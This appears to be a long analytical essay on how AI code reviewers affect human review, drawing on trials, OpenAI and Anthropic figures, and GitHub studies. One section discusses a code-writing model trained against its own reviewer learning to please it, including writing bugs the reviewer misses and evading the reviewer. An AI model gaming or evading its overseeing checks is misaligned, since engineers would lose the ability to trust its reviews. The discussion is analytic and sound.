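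One trial did find large time savings. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports an experiment with over 200 engineers, some of whom had an AI reviewer of that name. According to *Intuition to Evidence* (2025), the average review took 23% less time per pull request and 40% less per line of code. The tool's builders also ran the experiment, and review duration isn't the same as reviewing effort. A pull request might close sooner because its author fixed the problems the AI flagged before a colleague opened it, which would be a benefit, or because the colleague read less carefully. A trial has to measure missed bugs as well as time to distinguish these. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at another company where average closing times rose after AI comments arrived, so even on this measure the direction of the effect isn't consistent.

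Reviewers can limit the time they spend on AI comments by dismissing most of them. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice* (2024), Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues gave comments from GPT-4o to 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft during their normal work. Over 587 reviews, the reviewers accepted 8.1% of the comments at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft. They accepted suggestions for tidying up code several times as often as comments about what the code did. They spent a median of 43 seconds per change dealing with the comments.

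By contrast, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 gave them. The models and tasks differed, but I suspect the main reason is that nobody in an experiment has to act on the trivial comments they keep, whereas at work a colleague does. The 89% is therefore weak evidence of how useful the comments would be in a real project. Olewicki and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so their study can't show whether reviewers caught more bugs or looked in different places.

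### When the AI is wrong

None of these trials separated reviews where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, but an experiment on video games did. Zhang, Xu and Pan (2025), in *Experiment Report*, asked 276 people, mostly young gamers, to spot visual defects in screenshots, with or without a report from GPT-4o. The reports raised the average score from 41.3% to 62.7% of the available points, but the effect depended heavily on the report's quality.

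| The AI's report | Score without AI | Score with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recorded error | 41.3% | 68.0% |
| Described the scene correctly, misjudged the defect | 37.0% | 51.7% |
| Got both the scene and the defect wrong | 30.6% | 9.8% |
| Missed a real defect | 34.8% | 24.6% |
| Reported a defect that wasn't there | 27.3% | 26.3% |

People did far worse with a thoroughly wrong report than with none. They also missed more defects when the AI had overlooked them, which is the danger with code that a review tool doesn't flag. But an accurate description of the scene seems to have helped them reject a wrong verdict. The participants spent about six minutes on 40 screenshots, so they had little time to check anything. Developers have more time, but code is harder to check than a picture.

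In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. They accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the label credited a person or an AI made no detectable difference. This kind of over-reliance may come less from trust in AI than from the difficulty of checking a ready-made answer.

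Explanations might make an AI's advice easier to check, but they can also make it more persuasive. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people who knew Python nine small pull requests with advice from GPT-4o. The advice was a recommendation to accept or reject, shown alone, with comments, or with both comments and explanations attached to highlighted code. Participants trusted the AI most when they saw the explanations, but followed its recommendation most often (89%) when they saw comments without explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that the explanations prompted people to question the advice. The time people took didn't differ significantly across the three formats.

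### What a better model would change

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are now far behind the best models, so some of these results are out of date, most clearly the number of inserted issues that developers caught. GPT-4 missed more than half of these issues, while developers who had the complete review caught nearly all of them. A current model would probably catch a number somewhere in between, and the final reviews would improve with it. The low acceptance rates at Mozilla and Ubisoft also depend at least partly on the model, because a critic with higher precision gives reviewers less to dismiss.

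The time results depend more on how developers behave. Even a complete and correct list saved no time, because the developers didn't know they could rely on it. They were also new to the tool. After months with a reliable critic, they might check its findings faster or stop reading unflagged code. Either would save time, but skipping unflagged code would be harmless only while the critic caught nearly everything.

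Reviewers tend to look where the critic has commented, and the harm from this narrowed attention depends on how many bugs the critic leaves unflagged. A better model leaves fewer, but those are likely to be the subtle ones that a reviewer finds only by reading carefully.

Few controlled trials have tested how current models affect human code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, still relies on Tufano and colleagues' experiment for its controlled evidence. Newman and colleagues call the research on review quality and speed mixed, even though many developers say AI helps with both. Most recent experiments have tested related questions. For example, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which had up to 35 participants, found that developers who used a language model wrote code faster but were then slower to find bugs in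 it.

New trials are also getting harder to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to repeat its earlier experiment on how much AI speeds up programming. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR concluded that its new data were unreliable. It thinks the refusals probably made the speedup look smaller than it was. A trial of code review would face the same problem if the developers who rely most on AI reviewers were least willing to give them up.

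## The reviewers OpenAI and Anthropic run on their own code

OpenAI and Anthropic each run an AI reviewer on nearly every change their engineers make. Their published figures cover far more reviews than the controlled trials did, and come from engineers doing their normal work with much newer models than GPT-4. But the figures have no control group, and each company sells the reviewer it is reporting on.

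### What changed after CriticGPT

CriticGPT read one question and one short answer. OpenAI's later reviewer is part of Codex, the company's coding agent, which can search files, run commands and work through a task in many steps. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer access to the whole repository (all the files in a project), let it run code, and trained it specifically for code review. It is an agentic reviewer, meaning that it can investigate a change instead of only reading the changed lines.

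Many harmful changes look fine if you read only the changed lines. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) describes a hypothetical cleanup of Codex's own code that renames a notification from "rawResponseItem/completed" to "rawResponseItem/done". The edit is one line long and the program still compiles, but another OpenAI product, Codex Cloud, listens for the old name and would stop receiving the notification. A critic that can search the repository can look for other uses of the old name.

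Running code helps a reviewer rule out hallucinated bugs. If the reviewer suspects that a function fails on an empty list, it can call the function with one and see what happens. CriticGPT could only reason about the code, so it had to report or drop such a suspicion without testing it.

OpenAI paid experienced engineers to grade comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, reading only the changed lines, found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training it for review improved the results further. Reducing both kinds of error is a bigger advance than CriticGPT's search procedure, which mostly traded missed problems against false alarms. The graders struggled with unfamiliar code, so it is more certain that the reviews improved than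 by how much.

Even the whole repository doesn't contain everything a colleague knows. It may not explain why an old name has to stay or what the author was trying to do. OpenAI therefore lets teams write review rules in a file called AGENTS.md, which Codex reads before it reviews a change. The Codex team has a rule that protects the notification in Srikanth's example.

Srikanth reports a test of such rules on a set of known violations, mixed with safe changes that looked similar. Codex found 98% of the violations with the rules and 58.3% without them. The improvement isn't surprising, since the rules told Codex what to look for. But without them, a recent AI reviewer missed about two in five of the problems that this test counted as important to a particular team.

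Rules like these could save reviewers some time, because an engineer can write an explanation once instead of repeating it on every pull request. But Srikanth found that broad instructions easily created noise, and that short rules worked better when they covered a small part of the code and described a safe change.

### Why OpenAI preferred precision

OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision. Trębacz and colleagues argue that defences often fail because they are so impractical that people stop using them. CriticGPT's contractors were paid to read whatever it wrote, but a software engineer with a deadline can ignore a review bot, and even an accurate bug report is useless if nobody reads it. Reviewers at Mozilla and Ubisoft dismissed more than nine in ten of a review bot's comments.

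Their formula for the value of a comment also gives a rule for when to post one. The value is above zero only if the probability *p* that the comment is correct is high enough:

$$p > \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

Here *S* is again the cost saved, *V* the cost of checking and *F* the cost of a false alarm.

In the earlier example, catching a real bug saved an hour, and the break-even point was 15/70, or about 21%. The table changes only the time saved and keeps the example's 5 minutes for checking and 10 for a false alarm.

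| Time saved if the comment is correct | Chance of being correct needed to break even |
| --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 6% |
| 1 hour | 21% |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 75% |
| 5 minutes | 100% |
| 2 minutes | Impossible |

In the last row, the engineer loses time even if every comment is right, because each one takes 5 minutes to check and saves only 2. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a review comment pointing out a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook. The review comment is correct, but the notebook's owner would have been better off without it.

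The formula also shows why a reviewer's average precision can be misleading. Consider again the critic that reports 30 problems in a piece of code, 12 of them real. Suppose a stricter setting would report only eight, seven of them real. The longer list adds 22 comments, only five of which identify real bugs. Under the same time assumptions as before, an engineer would spend 280 minutes on the extra comments, which is worthwhile only if each of the five bugs saves at least 56 minutes. That seems easy to meet for a payment system but might not be for an internal dashboard.

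OpenAI therefore lets teams adjust the balance for different parts of their code, and Trębacz and colleagues call their own default "an opinionated guess". On GitHub, Codex by default flags only issues it rates P0 or P1, the two highest priorities.

The time needed to check a comment varies too. If every check took an hour, as one of Trębacz's did, a comment about a four-hour bug would need a 28% chance of being correct, not 6%. A reviewer can therefore become more useful without finding more bugs by supplying better evidence, such as the exact line or an input that makes the program fail. The engineer can then check more comments in the same time.

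The harm from a false alarm is the hardest to estimate. One bad comment might waste ten minutes of an engineer's time, but after several, the engineer may skip the next good one. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but makes a clean review less informative, because the engineer can't tell whether the reviewer found nothing or withheld a possible problem because its confidence was too low.

### Why the reviewer shouldn't also be the training signal

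OpenAI also uses automated checks to train the models that write code. A model attempts a programming task, a checker scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Trębacz and colleagues think that a single reviewer used both to score these attempts and to review engineers' pull requests would do badly at both.

False alarms do much less harm in training than in deployed code review. Suppose a model makes 1,000 good attempts and an oversensitive checker rejects 200 of them. The company wastes some computing power, but the model can still learn from the other 800. If a deployed reviewer raised one false alarm on each of 200 pull requests, and each took an engineer 15 minutes, the engineers would lose 50 hours. A reviewer for people should therefore be more selective than a training checker, which should catch as many mistakes as possible.

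In training, the checker can also have extra details about the task and can hold the model strictly to its instructions, but a real pull request may have a two-sentence description and follow unwritten conventions. A checker trained with complete instructions might treat its guess about the author's intentions as a requirement and flag code that doesn't meet it.

Training a model to satisfy the same reviewer that later inspects its work creates a further danger. The model may learn to write whatever the reviewer likes, which Trębacz and colleagues say could make its output overly cautious or stylised. For example, it might add error handling for situations that can't occur, which the reviewer would approve but the code's maintainers would not. Worse, the model could learn to write bugs that the reviewer doesn't notice, and a clean review would then be weaker evidence that the code is sound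 than it was before the training.

OpenAI reduces these risks by treating review for people as a separate training task. The reviewer and the writer are still the same underlying Codex model with different instructions, so they aren't completely separate. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz said one risk of the approach is that models could learn to evade the reviewer.

### OpenAI's results

By late 2025 the reviewer was checking every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and many engineers also ran it before submitting their code. Outside the company, it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day in October 2025. Trębacz and colleagues report these adoption rates, meaning the share of comments after which the author changed the code:

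| Comments on | Adoption rate |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests written entirely by Codex in the cloud | 46% |
| Pull requests written by people | 53% |
| All pull requests inside OpenAI | 52.7% |

The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely. If each of those had one comment, authors changed about one in six of all the fully Codex-written pull requests, which is a substantial share for code that a model had presented as finished. The share would be higher if many had several comments.

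An adoption rate of around half is also far above the 7–8% acceptance rates at Mozilla and Ubisoft, although accepting a comment isn't quite the same as changing the code. Better models and the emphasis on precision probably both helped. OpenAI's engineers may also be unusually willing to use their own company's tool. Independent researchers have measured adoption on public projects, where this willingness would matter less.

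If we treat every adopted comment as correct and every other one as a false alarm, we can use 52.7% in the formula as the share of correct comments. If checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, the average correct comment has to save about 18 minutes to break even. Many real bugs would take up more time than that. But an author may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one because changing the code is easier than arguing. OpenAI's authors often had Codex make the change, which made agreeing even easier.

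The difference between 46% and 53% could arise because Codex's code contains fewer serious problems, because the reviewer judges it less well, or because people care less about perfecting code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both kinds of code, but acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. The most worrying possibility is that the reviewer overlooks certain bugs in Codex's code. Adoption rates can't reveal this, because the reviewer wouldn't comment on those bugs and the rate would stay the same.

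The company also reports that more than 80% of reactions to comments were positive and that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later. It doesn't say how large that decline was. That figure would have been more useful than the reactions, since engineers choose which comments to react to, and a bug the reviewer missed has no comment.

Trębacz said that engineers were starting to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many issues slip through and didn't consider this a prominent problem in November 2025. Over-reliance could still grow as the reviewer improves, because engineers will have fewer bad experiences to remind them that approved code can still have bugs.

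### How much thinking a review needs

Reviewing code at this scale is practical partly because it can take less computing than writing code. An agent that fixes a bug may have to explore many files and try several approaches, while a reviewer can check a few specific suspicions. Trębacz and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the reviewer's inference budget, the amount of text it may generate during a review.

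Researchers collected issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found in OpenAI's code and people had confirmed. They then ran GPT-5.1-Codex on the same changes with different token budgets and counted how many of the issues it found. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the tokens used by the model that wrote the code. More thinking mostly reduced false alarms and made the reviewer's confidence more accurate.

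Recall was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people at every budget, and it fell faster there as the budget shrank. The reviewer therefore needs more reasoning to find the same share of known problems in model-written code, which matters for costs because that code is growing fastest. The lower recall also fits poorly with the reassuring comparison of adoption rates, although the two samples of issues may have differed in difficulty.

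The test contains only bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had already found. These are the kind of bug that such a reviewer can find, so recall on all bugs is almost certainly lower. Any new bugs that the reviewer found with its extra thinking time didn't count.

### Anthropic's Code Review

Anthropic's reviewer is part of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic used the reviewer internally for months before releasing it to business customers in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes it as slower and more expensive than the company's existing tool, but more thorough.

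When an engineer opens a pull request, the system starts several agents that read the change and the surrounding code in parallel. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem. Large or complex changes get more agents. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against the code's behavior and drops false positives. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and attaches them to the relevant lines.

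This design tries to improve recall and precision at separate stages. Several agents looking for different things should catch more problems than a single agent reading the code once, but they will also produce more false alarms, which automated verification is meant to filter out before an engineer sees them. In an invented example, the agents report 30 suspected problems, 12 of them real. Verification removes 15 of the 18 false alarms and one real bug, so the engineer sees 14 findings, 11 of them real. The design takes more computing than a single pass, and no person sees a real bug that verification wrongly rejects.

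Each finding has one of three labels. "Important" marks a bug the author should fix before merging, "Nit" marks a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" marks a bug that was already in the code. In one example, the system was reviewing a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an older bug nearby that wiped a store of encryption keys on every sync. A person reviewing only the change would have had little reason to look there. Findings like this are valuable, but they add work unrelated to approving the change.

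At launch, Anthropic's Code Review could not approve or block pull requests, and a human still had to approve them. The system was therefore meant to help reviewers cover more code, and any time it saved depended on how they used its findings.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic says the amount of code per engineer tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. After it introduced its Code Review tool, the share of pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect.

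| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 changed lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 changed lines | 84% | 7.5 |

The rise from 16% to 54% shows that many more changes now get some kind of detailed attention, but not that people give more of it. Suppose a company goes from 100 pull requests a week to 300. The number receiving substantive comments would rise from 16 to 162, about tenfold. But if people still comment on only 16, the share with substantive human comments would have fallen to about 5%, and the AI would account for the entire increase. That might be a good result, but the AI would have replaced some human review rather than helped each reviewer get through more.

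The 1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings engineers rated. Anthropic attaches thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to each comment, but busy engineers often don't click them. If engineers rated only 5% of the findings, the 1% marked incorrect would be one in five of those rated. Engineers may also leave a finding unrated when they aren't sure whether it's correct.

A finding can be correct but not worth acting on. At OpenAI, authors made no change after nearly half the comments, and presumably many of those comments were true but unimportant. Anthropic's 1% is therefore little help in estimating how many findings are nitpicks. It also doesn't show that Code Review is 50 times as accurate as Codex, because Anthropic counted explicit objections and OpenAI counted changes to the code.

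Code Review may miss more bugs in large changes, as human reviewers do. It averaged at least one finding per 100 lines in changes under 50 lines, but fewer than 0.75 per 100 lines in changes over 1,000 lines. The difference may instead be because large changes contain more repetitive code with fewer bugs. Anthropic gives no estimate of how many bugs Code Review misses, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

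Large changes with any findings average about nine, a number similar to that in the AI reviews in Tufano and colleagues' trial. Those reviews seemed to narrow where developers looked. Anthropic's findings are probably far better than GPT-4's were, but a human reviewer who works through nine of them may still look less closely at the rest of a thousand-line change.

Anthropic's March figures also leave out the time people spend reviewing code. If code per engineer triples and people review it as they did before, an engineer who spent six hours a week on review would need 18. To keep that at six hours, Code Review would have to cut the human effort per line by two thirds. Anthropic also reports an increase in comments, which somebody has to read.

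In one case, Code Review flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for a production service. Anthropic says such a change would normally get quick approval, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught the problem. This is good evidence that the tool can find a serious bug a person would miss. But the tool saved little reviewer time here, because a human would have reviewed the change quickly anyway.

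### Twenty minutes and twenty dollars

At launch, a review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. The author can do something else while waiting but has to return to the change when the findings arrive. People often wait much longer for a colleague's review, so the delay matters most for small or urgent changes.

If an engineer's time costs $120 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 10 minutes of that time. The review pays for itself if it saves those 10 minutes, or if one review in 30 prevents a bug that would have taken five hours to deal with. This seems a reasonable price for important code, even if human reviewers work no faster.

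The price looks less reasonable when agents submit thousands of changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports that some developers doubted whether the price and the wait were practical for teams with many pull requests. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, puts the number of changes to Anthropic's main shared repository at about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. At $20 per review, reviewing 30,000 changes once each would cost a customer $600,000 a day. Anthropic presumably pays less than it charges, but its cost still grows with the number of changes, unlike a human reviewer's salary.

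The cost rises further if a team has Code Review run again after every revision, since authors usually revise a pull request several times. Five reviews of one change would cost $75 to $125. The command for requesting a review also signed the pull request up for a new review after each revision, until Anthropic changed this in July 2026.

A reviewer that keeps finding something to mention can prolong a review for a long time. The documentation suggests telling Code Review to stop posting new nits after its first pass, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach a seventh round over style. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request on the Claude Code team that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

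### What changed during 2026

The documentation still gave the same average price and time in August 2026. In October, *Anthropic’s code review push looks useful*, by the pseudonymous commentator claudenews (2026), put the time at six to ten minutes. That would be a large improvement, but this is weak evidence for it. By November, Code Review had left preview, and teams could choose a quick, standard or deep review for each repository. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Ship*, customers can see their own average cost per review before they extend Code Review to more repositories.

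Engineers who run a review themselves can also choose how much it reports. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that the lowest setting shows only the highest-confidence findings, while higher settings add less certain ones. Like OpenAI, Anthropic therefore leaves part of the choice between precision and recall to the user.

Anthropic made a more important change when it began selling an agent that can approve code. In March the company had called approval a human decision. Eight months later, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced two further agents, both in beta. PR Steward changes code in response to review comments and failed tests. Claude Approvals can approve routine changes by itself if the team's written policy allows it, though Anthropic recommends that most customers first run it in a mode where it only reports what it would have decided.

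PR Steward will also make adoption rates harder to interpret. If one agent comments on a change and another makes the correction, the comment may count as adopted even though no person has judged whether it was right.

The team that builds Claude Code already works in roughly this way. Claude writes about 90% of its code. Wang describes a process in which Claude tests a change before anyone opens a pull request, then several agents look for bugs and others vote on each finding. A separate classifier estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person. The team's goal is for most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author, without more reverts or incidents. (To revert a change is to undo it after merging.)

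This goal is directly about saving people's time. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long a change waits for a person. It uses reverts and incidents to check whether it has really saved time, since an hour saved on review is no gain if someone spends it repairing the damage. But much of the saving comes from having fewer people read each change, which lets each person approve more changes without becoming better or faster at reviewing.

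From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted fell by more than 40%. This is the best result either company has reported, because it measures failures during a large increase in volume. Each change had become safer, but people may still have had slightly more failures to deal with. If the number of merged pull requests had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted about 20% more pull requests in total.

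The result isn't due to Code Review alone, because the team also relied on automated tests, a separate security review, gradual releases and feature flags, which can turn off a new feature without removing its code. A team that turns off a broken feature with a flag, or quickly fixes the bug, may not need to revert anything. The revert rate can also fall if agents submit many more small, safe changes. Every reviewer in the process is a version of Claude, which may share the blind spots of the Claude that wrote the code. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's blog post, reports that a second model found serious bugs in 29 of 51 changes Claude had passed.

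OpenAI has had similar growth. Srikanth wrote in July 2026 that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025 and that review could quickly become the bottleneck. By then, AI was already reviewing every internal pull request. Srikanth still called Codex an additional reviewer and left enforcement to tests and required approvals.

### Replaying past incidents at Datadog

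Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, tested Codex on known failures, whereas comments, reactions and adoption rates all start from what the reviewer found. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how the company reconstructed the pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and ran Codex on each one as if the original review were still going on. Datadog then asked the engineers responsible for each incident whether Codex's comments would have made a difference.

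They said yes in more than 10 cases, about 22% of the incidents, so Datadog must have examined roughly 50. All these pull requests had passed the company's normal code review. The test therefore measures whether an AI reviewer catches serious natural bugs that people have missed, which CriticGPT's main experiments couldn't measure. Codex also did better than the other tools Datadog tried.

The percentage is imprecise because it comes from so few incidents. If they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 13% and 35%. OpenAI also published the result as a customer story, and a company is unlikely to publish a disappointing one.

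Hindsight probably raised the number as well. The engineers already knew what had gone wrong, so a vague warning about the right file could look like an accurate prediction. Before the incident, the change's author might have read the same warning, looked briefly, found nothing and dismissed it. Datadog could have reduced this problem by showing engineers who didn't know the outcomes these comments mixed with others on similar changes that caused no incident, and asking which ones they would have acted on.

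Testing Codex on harmless changes would also show how much work its warnings create for engineers. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 pull requests cause an incident and Codex gives a useful warning about two of them. If it comments on 36% of all pull requests, as it did on those written entirely by Codex, engineers have to read its comments on about 3,600 changes to find those two warnings. Many of the other comments would point out smaller bugs worth fixing, and preventing two serious incidents might justify the effort anyway. But OpenAI's account gives no figure for false alarms or for the time savings, which Datadog's Brad Carter calls "real and important".

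## What happens to AI review comments on public GitHub projects

On a public GitHub project, anyone can see the replies and code changes that followed a comment from a review bot (an AI tool that automatically comments on pull requests). Researchers can therefore study commercial bots without relying on figures from the companies that sell them.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 active open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Each conversation starts with a comment on particular lines of code. Sixteen AI bots, including GitHub Copilot and CodeRabbit, started 56% of the conversations, and people started the rest.

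A GitHub reviewer can suggest replacement code in a comment, and the code's author can apply it directly. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted if the author changed the line to something closer to the suggestion than to the original, and that change was still present in the merged code.

| | AI bots | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Adoption rate | 16.6% | 56.5% |
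| Suggestions about defects | 33,019 | 616 |
| Adoption rate for these | 16.7% | 53.7% |

Authors adopted a much smaller share of the bots' suggestions than of people's, but the bots made so many that the totals were similar, at about 14,600 from bots and 14,500 from people. Roughly 5,500 of the adopted bot suggestions addressed defects, compared with 330 of the human ones. That comparison is unfair to the human reviewers, who included code in only about a fifth of the conversations they started and could have described many more bugs in words. Still, the bots contributed a lot of fixes.

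The AI tools also produced about five unadopted suggestions for each adopted one. Suppose again that checking a suggestion takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If 16.6% of suggestions are correct, each correct one has to save about 80 minutes to break even, compared with 18 minutes at OpenAI's internal adoption rate. If a developer spends only a minute in total on each bad suggestion, a correct one has to save only about 10 minutes. The effect on review capacity therefore depends heavily on how quickly people can recognise a useless comment, which the GitHub record doesn't show.

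### What bots and people comment on

More than 95% of the bots' comments were about improving code or fixing defects. Human reviewers also wrote many such comments, but 31% of their comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" They also discussed tests, and 4–6% of their comments shared knowledge, for example by pointing to an existing file the author could copy from.

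When human reviewers included code in comments that shared knowledge, authors adopted the code 75.8% of the time, the highest rate for any type of suggestion. These suggestions often concerned renamed classes or a project's conventions. The bots made too few suggestions of this type for a comparison.

The bots were also more assertive than people. They pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix, without asking anything, in 88% of their comments on human-written code, compared with 31% of people's. A reviewer who doesn't know why a line is there can ask the author, who may be able to answer in one sentence. If a bot calls the line a bug, the author has to check whether it is one. At least 85% of the conversations that bots started ended with the bot's first comment, while nearly half of those between people went on for several rounds.

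Adopted AI suggestions made the code slightly longer and more complex. On average, each one added 0.24 lines of code, compared with 0.09 for a human suggestion. Cyclomatic complexity, which counts the separate paths through a program, rose by 0.04 per AI suggestion and fell by 0.06 per human one. These changes are small, but they could add up over thousands of suggestions.

Longer code isn't necessarily worse, though. A check for an empty value adds a line and a path but may prevent a crash. About 38% of the bots' suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of people's, which could explain some of the difference. The pattern also varied by tool. Adopted suggestions from Greptile, another commercial bot, reduced complexity by almost one path each.

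### Success rates from 1% to 73%

Other researchers have reported very different success rates, partly because they studied different tools and partly because they counted different things.

In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied four older AI reviewers that projects ran through GitHub's automation system and that had enough comments to analyse. The researchers used language models to judge whether later changes dealt with each comment, after testing this method on 150 human-labelled comments. This is one of the fairer comparisons because they compared the bots with human reviewers in the same projects over the same periods.

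The best of the four, an open-source tool from CodeRabbit, commented on particular lines and had 19.2% of its comments addressed. The two tools that reviewed whole files had 4.2% and 0.9% of theirs addressed, and about 40% of the comments from one of them contained no specific suggestion. So a tool's design can make a large difference, even though all four relied on language models.

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used a much more generous measure, which was how often someone had marked the discussion as resolved. Across 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects, the rate was 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex.

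Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*. Of 31,073 comments with replies, from 239 projects, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025. But developers had replied to only 9% of CodeRabbit's comments. They have a reason to explain when they disagree but may just fix the code when they agree, so rejections are probably more common among these comments than in a random sample.

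| What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A later change dealt with the comment (Sun and colleagues) | 0.9–19.2% | 60.0% |
| The author adopted the suggested code (Zhong and colleagues) | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| A related change followed, with no human–AI exchange in between (Zhong and colleagues, human-written code only) | 24.5% | 47.6% |
| The developer's reply accepted the comment (Lin and colleagues, CodeRabbit only) | 36.4% | – |
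| Someone marked the discussion as resolved (Cynthia and colleagues) | 54.8–72.9% | – |

The highest figures count discussions marked as resolved, and they are the least informative because marking one takes a single click and doesn't require any change to the code. Some projects don't allow a merge until every discussion is resolved, so an author may mark a wrong bot comment as resolved just to merge the pull request. The measure can also miss comments that developers accepted. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which developers had replied, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the comment without marking the discussion as resolved.

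These figures also don't show that Copilot is a better reviewer than Codex. Functional defects made up only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments, compared with 89% of Codex's. Many of Copilot's other resolved comments concerned documentation or alternative ways to write something. A correction to documentation is usually easier to accept than a claim that the program does the wrong thing. That can't fully explain Codex's lower rate, because Cursor concentrated on functional defects almost as heavily and still had a higher rate than Codex.

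### Why adoption is a poor measure of correctness

Developers often agree that there is a problem but don't adopt the AI's suggested fix. Zhong and colleagues sampled 383 unadopted AI suggestions that someone had responded to. In 28.7% of them, the suggested code was wrong. But in 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in another 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, although the researchers found no matching change. All of these count as failures in the adoption rate.

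Developers also reject valid comments that don't suit them, which made up 42% of the rejected comments in Lin and colleagues' data. In one case, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a new function, and the developer replied that the code was a prototype and didn't need it yet. A human teammate would probably have known that and not made the comment.

Adoption can also be too high, because developers sometimes accept bad advice. Cynthia and colleagues found that developers acted on 75.5% of comments that included ready-to-apply code, compared with 64.6% of the others. This may be because a specific fix is more useful, or because developers can apply it with a click instead of thinking about the comment. None of these researchers checked whether the adopted changes were correct. In the experiment on code complexity described earlier, people accepted more incorrect revisions when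 the code was complex, so GitHub users probably accept some too.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's PR Steward make this worse because they may change the code in response to comments that no person has judged. When Cynthia and colleagues studied which comments were useful, they excluded those that AI accounts had resolved, about 3% of the total. But an agent working through a person's account looks like a person in GitHub's data.

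The human adoption rate is also biased, because a maintainer (someone who runs the project) can refuse to merge a pull request until the author makes a change, and a review bot usually can't. Some of the gap between 56.5% and 16.6% therefore comes from human reviewers' authority rather than the quality of their comments.

A company could raise its bot's adoption rate by having it comment only on typos. Authors would accept nearly all the comments, but the bot would catch no bugs that matter.

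### How often the bots are wrong

Developers' reasons for rejecting a comment are better evidence of its correctness than whether they changed the code. In Lin and colleagues' data, 58% of rejected comments were invalid because CodeRabbit had reported a problem that didn't exist, repeated something the developers had already dealt with, or raised a matter outside the scope of the pull request. These invalid comments made up about a third of all comments with replies, and those reporting problems that didn't exist made up about a quarter.

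These are still the developers' judgments, and GPT-5.1 classified most of the replies. Trębacz dismissed a comment that was correct, which suggests that some of the supposed false alarms were real bugs.

In 43% of the false alarms, CodeRabbit misunderstood the code it was commenting on, and in another 43% it didn't understand how the system was meant to work. Only 10% arose because it had missed code in another file. This suggests that further improvements will have to come mainly from better reasoning and from knowledge that isn't written in the code. It doesn't show that access to the whole repository is useless, because CodeRabbit already has that access.

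Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a project could hide them. The best model flagged 87% of the rejected comments, and developers had rejected 68% of the comments it flagged. Lin and colleagues consider this a practical filter.

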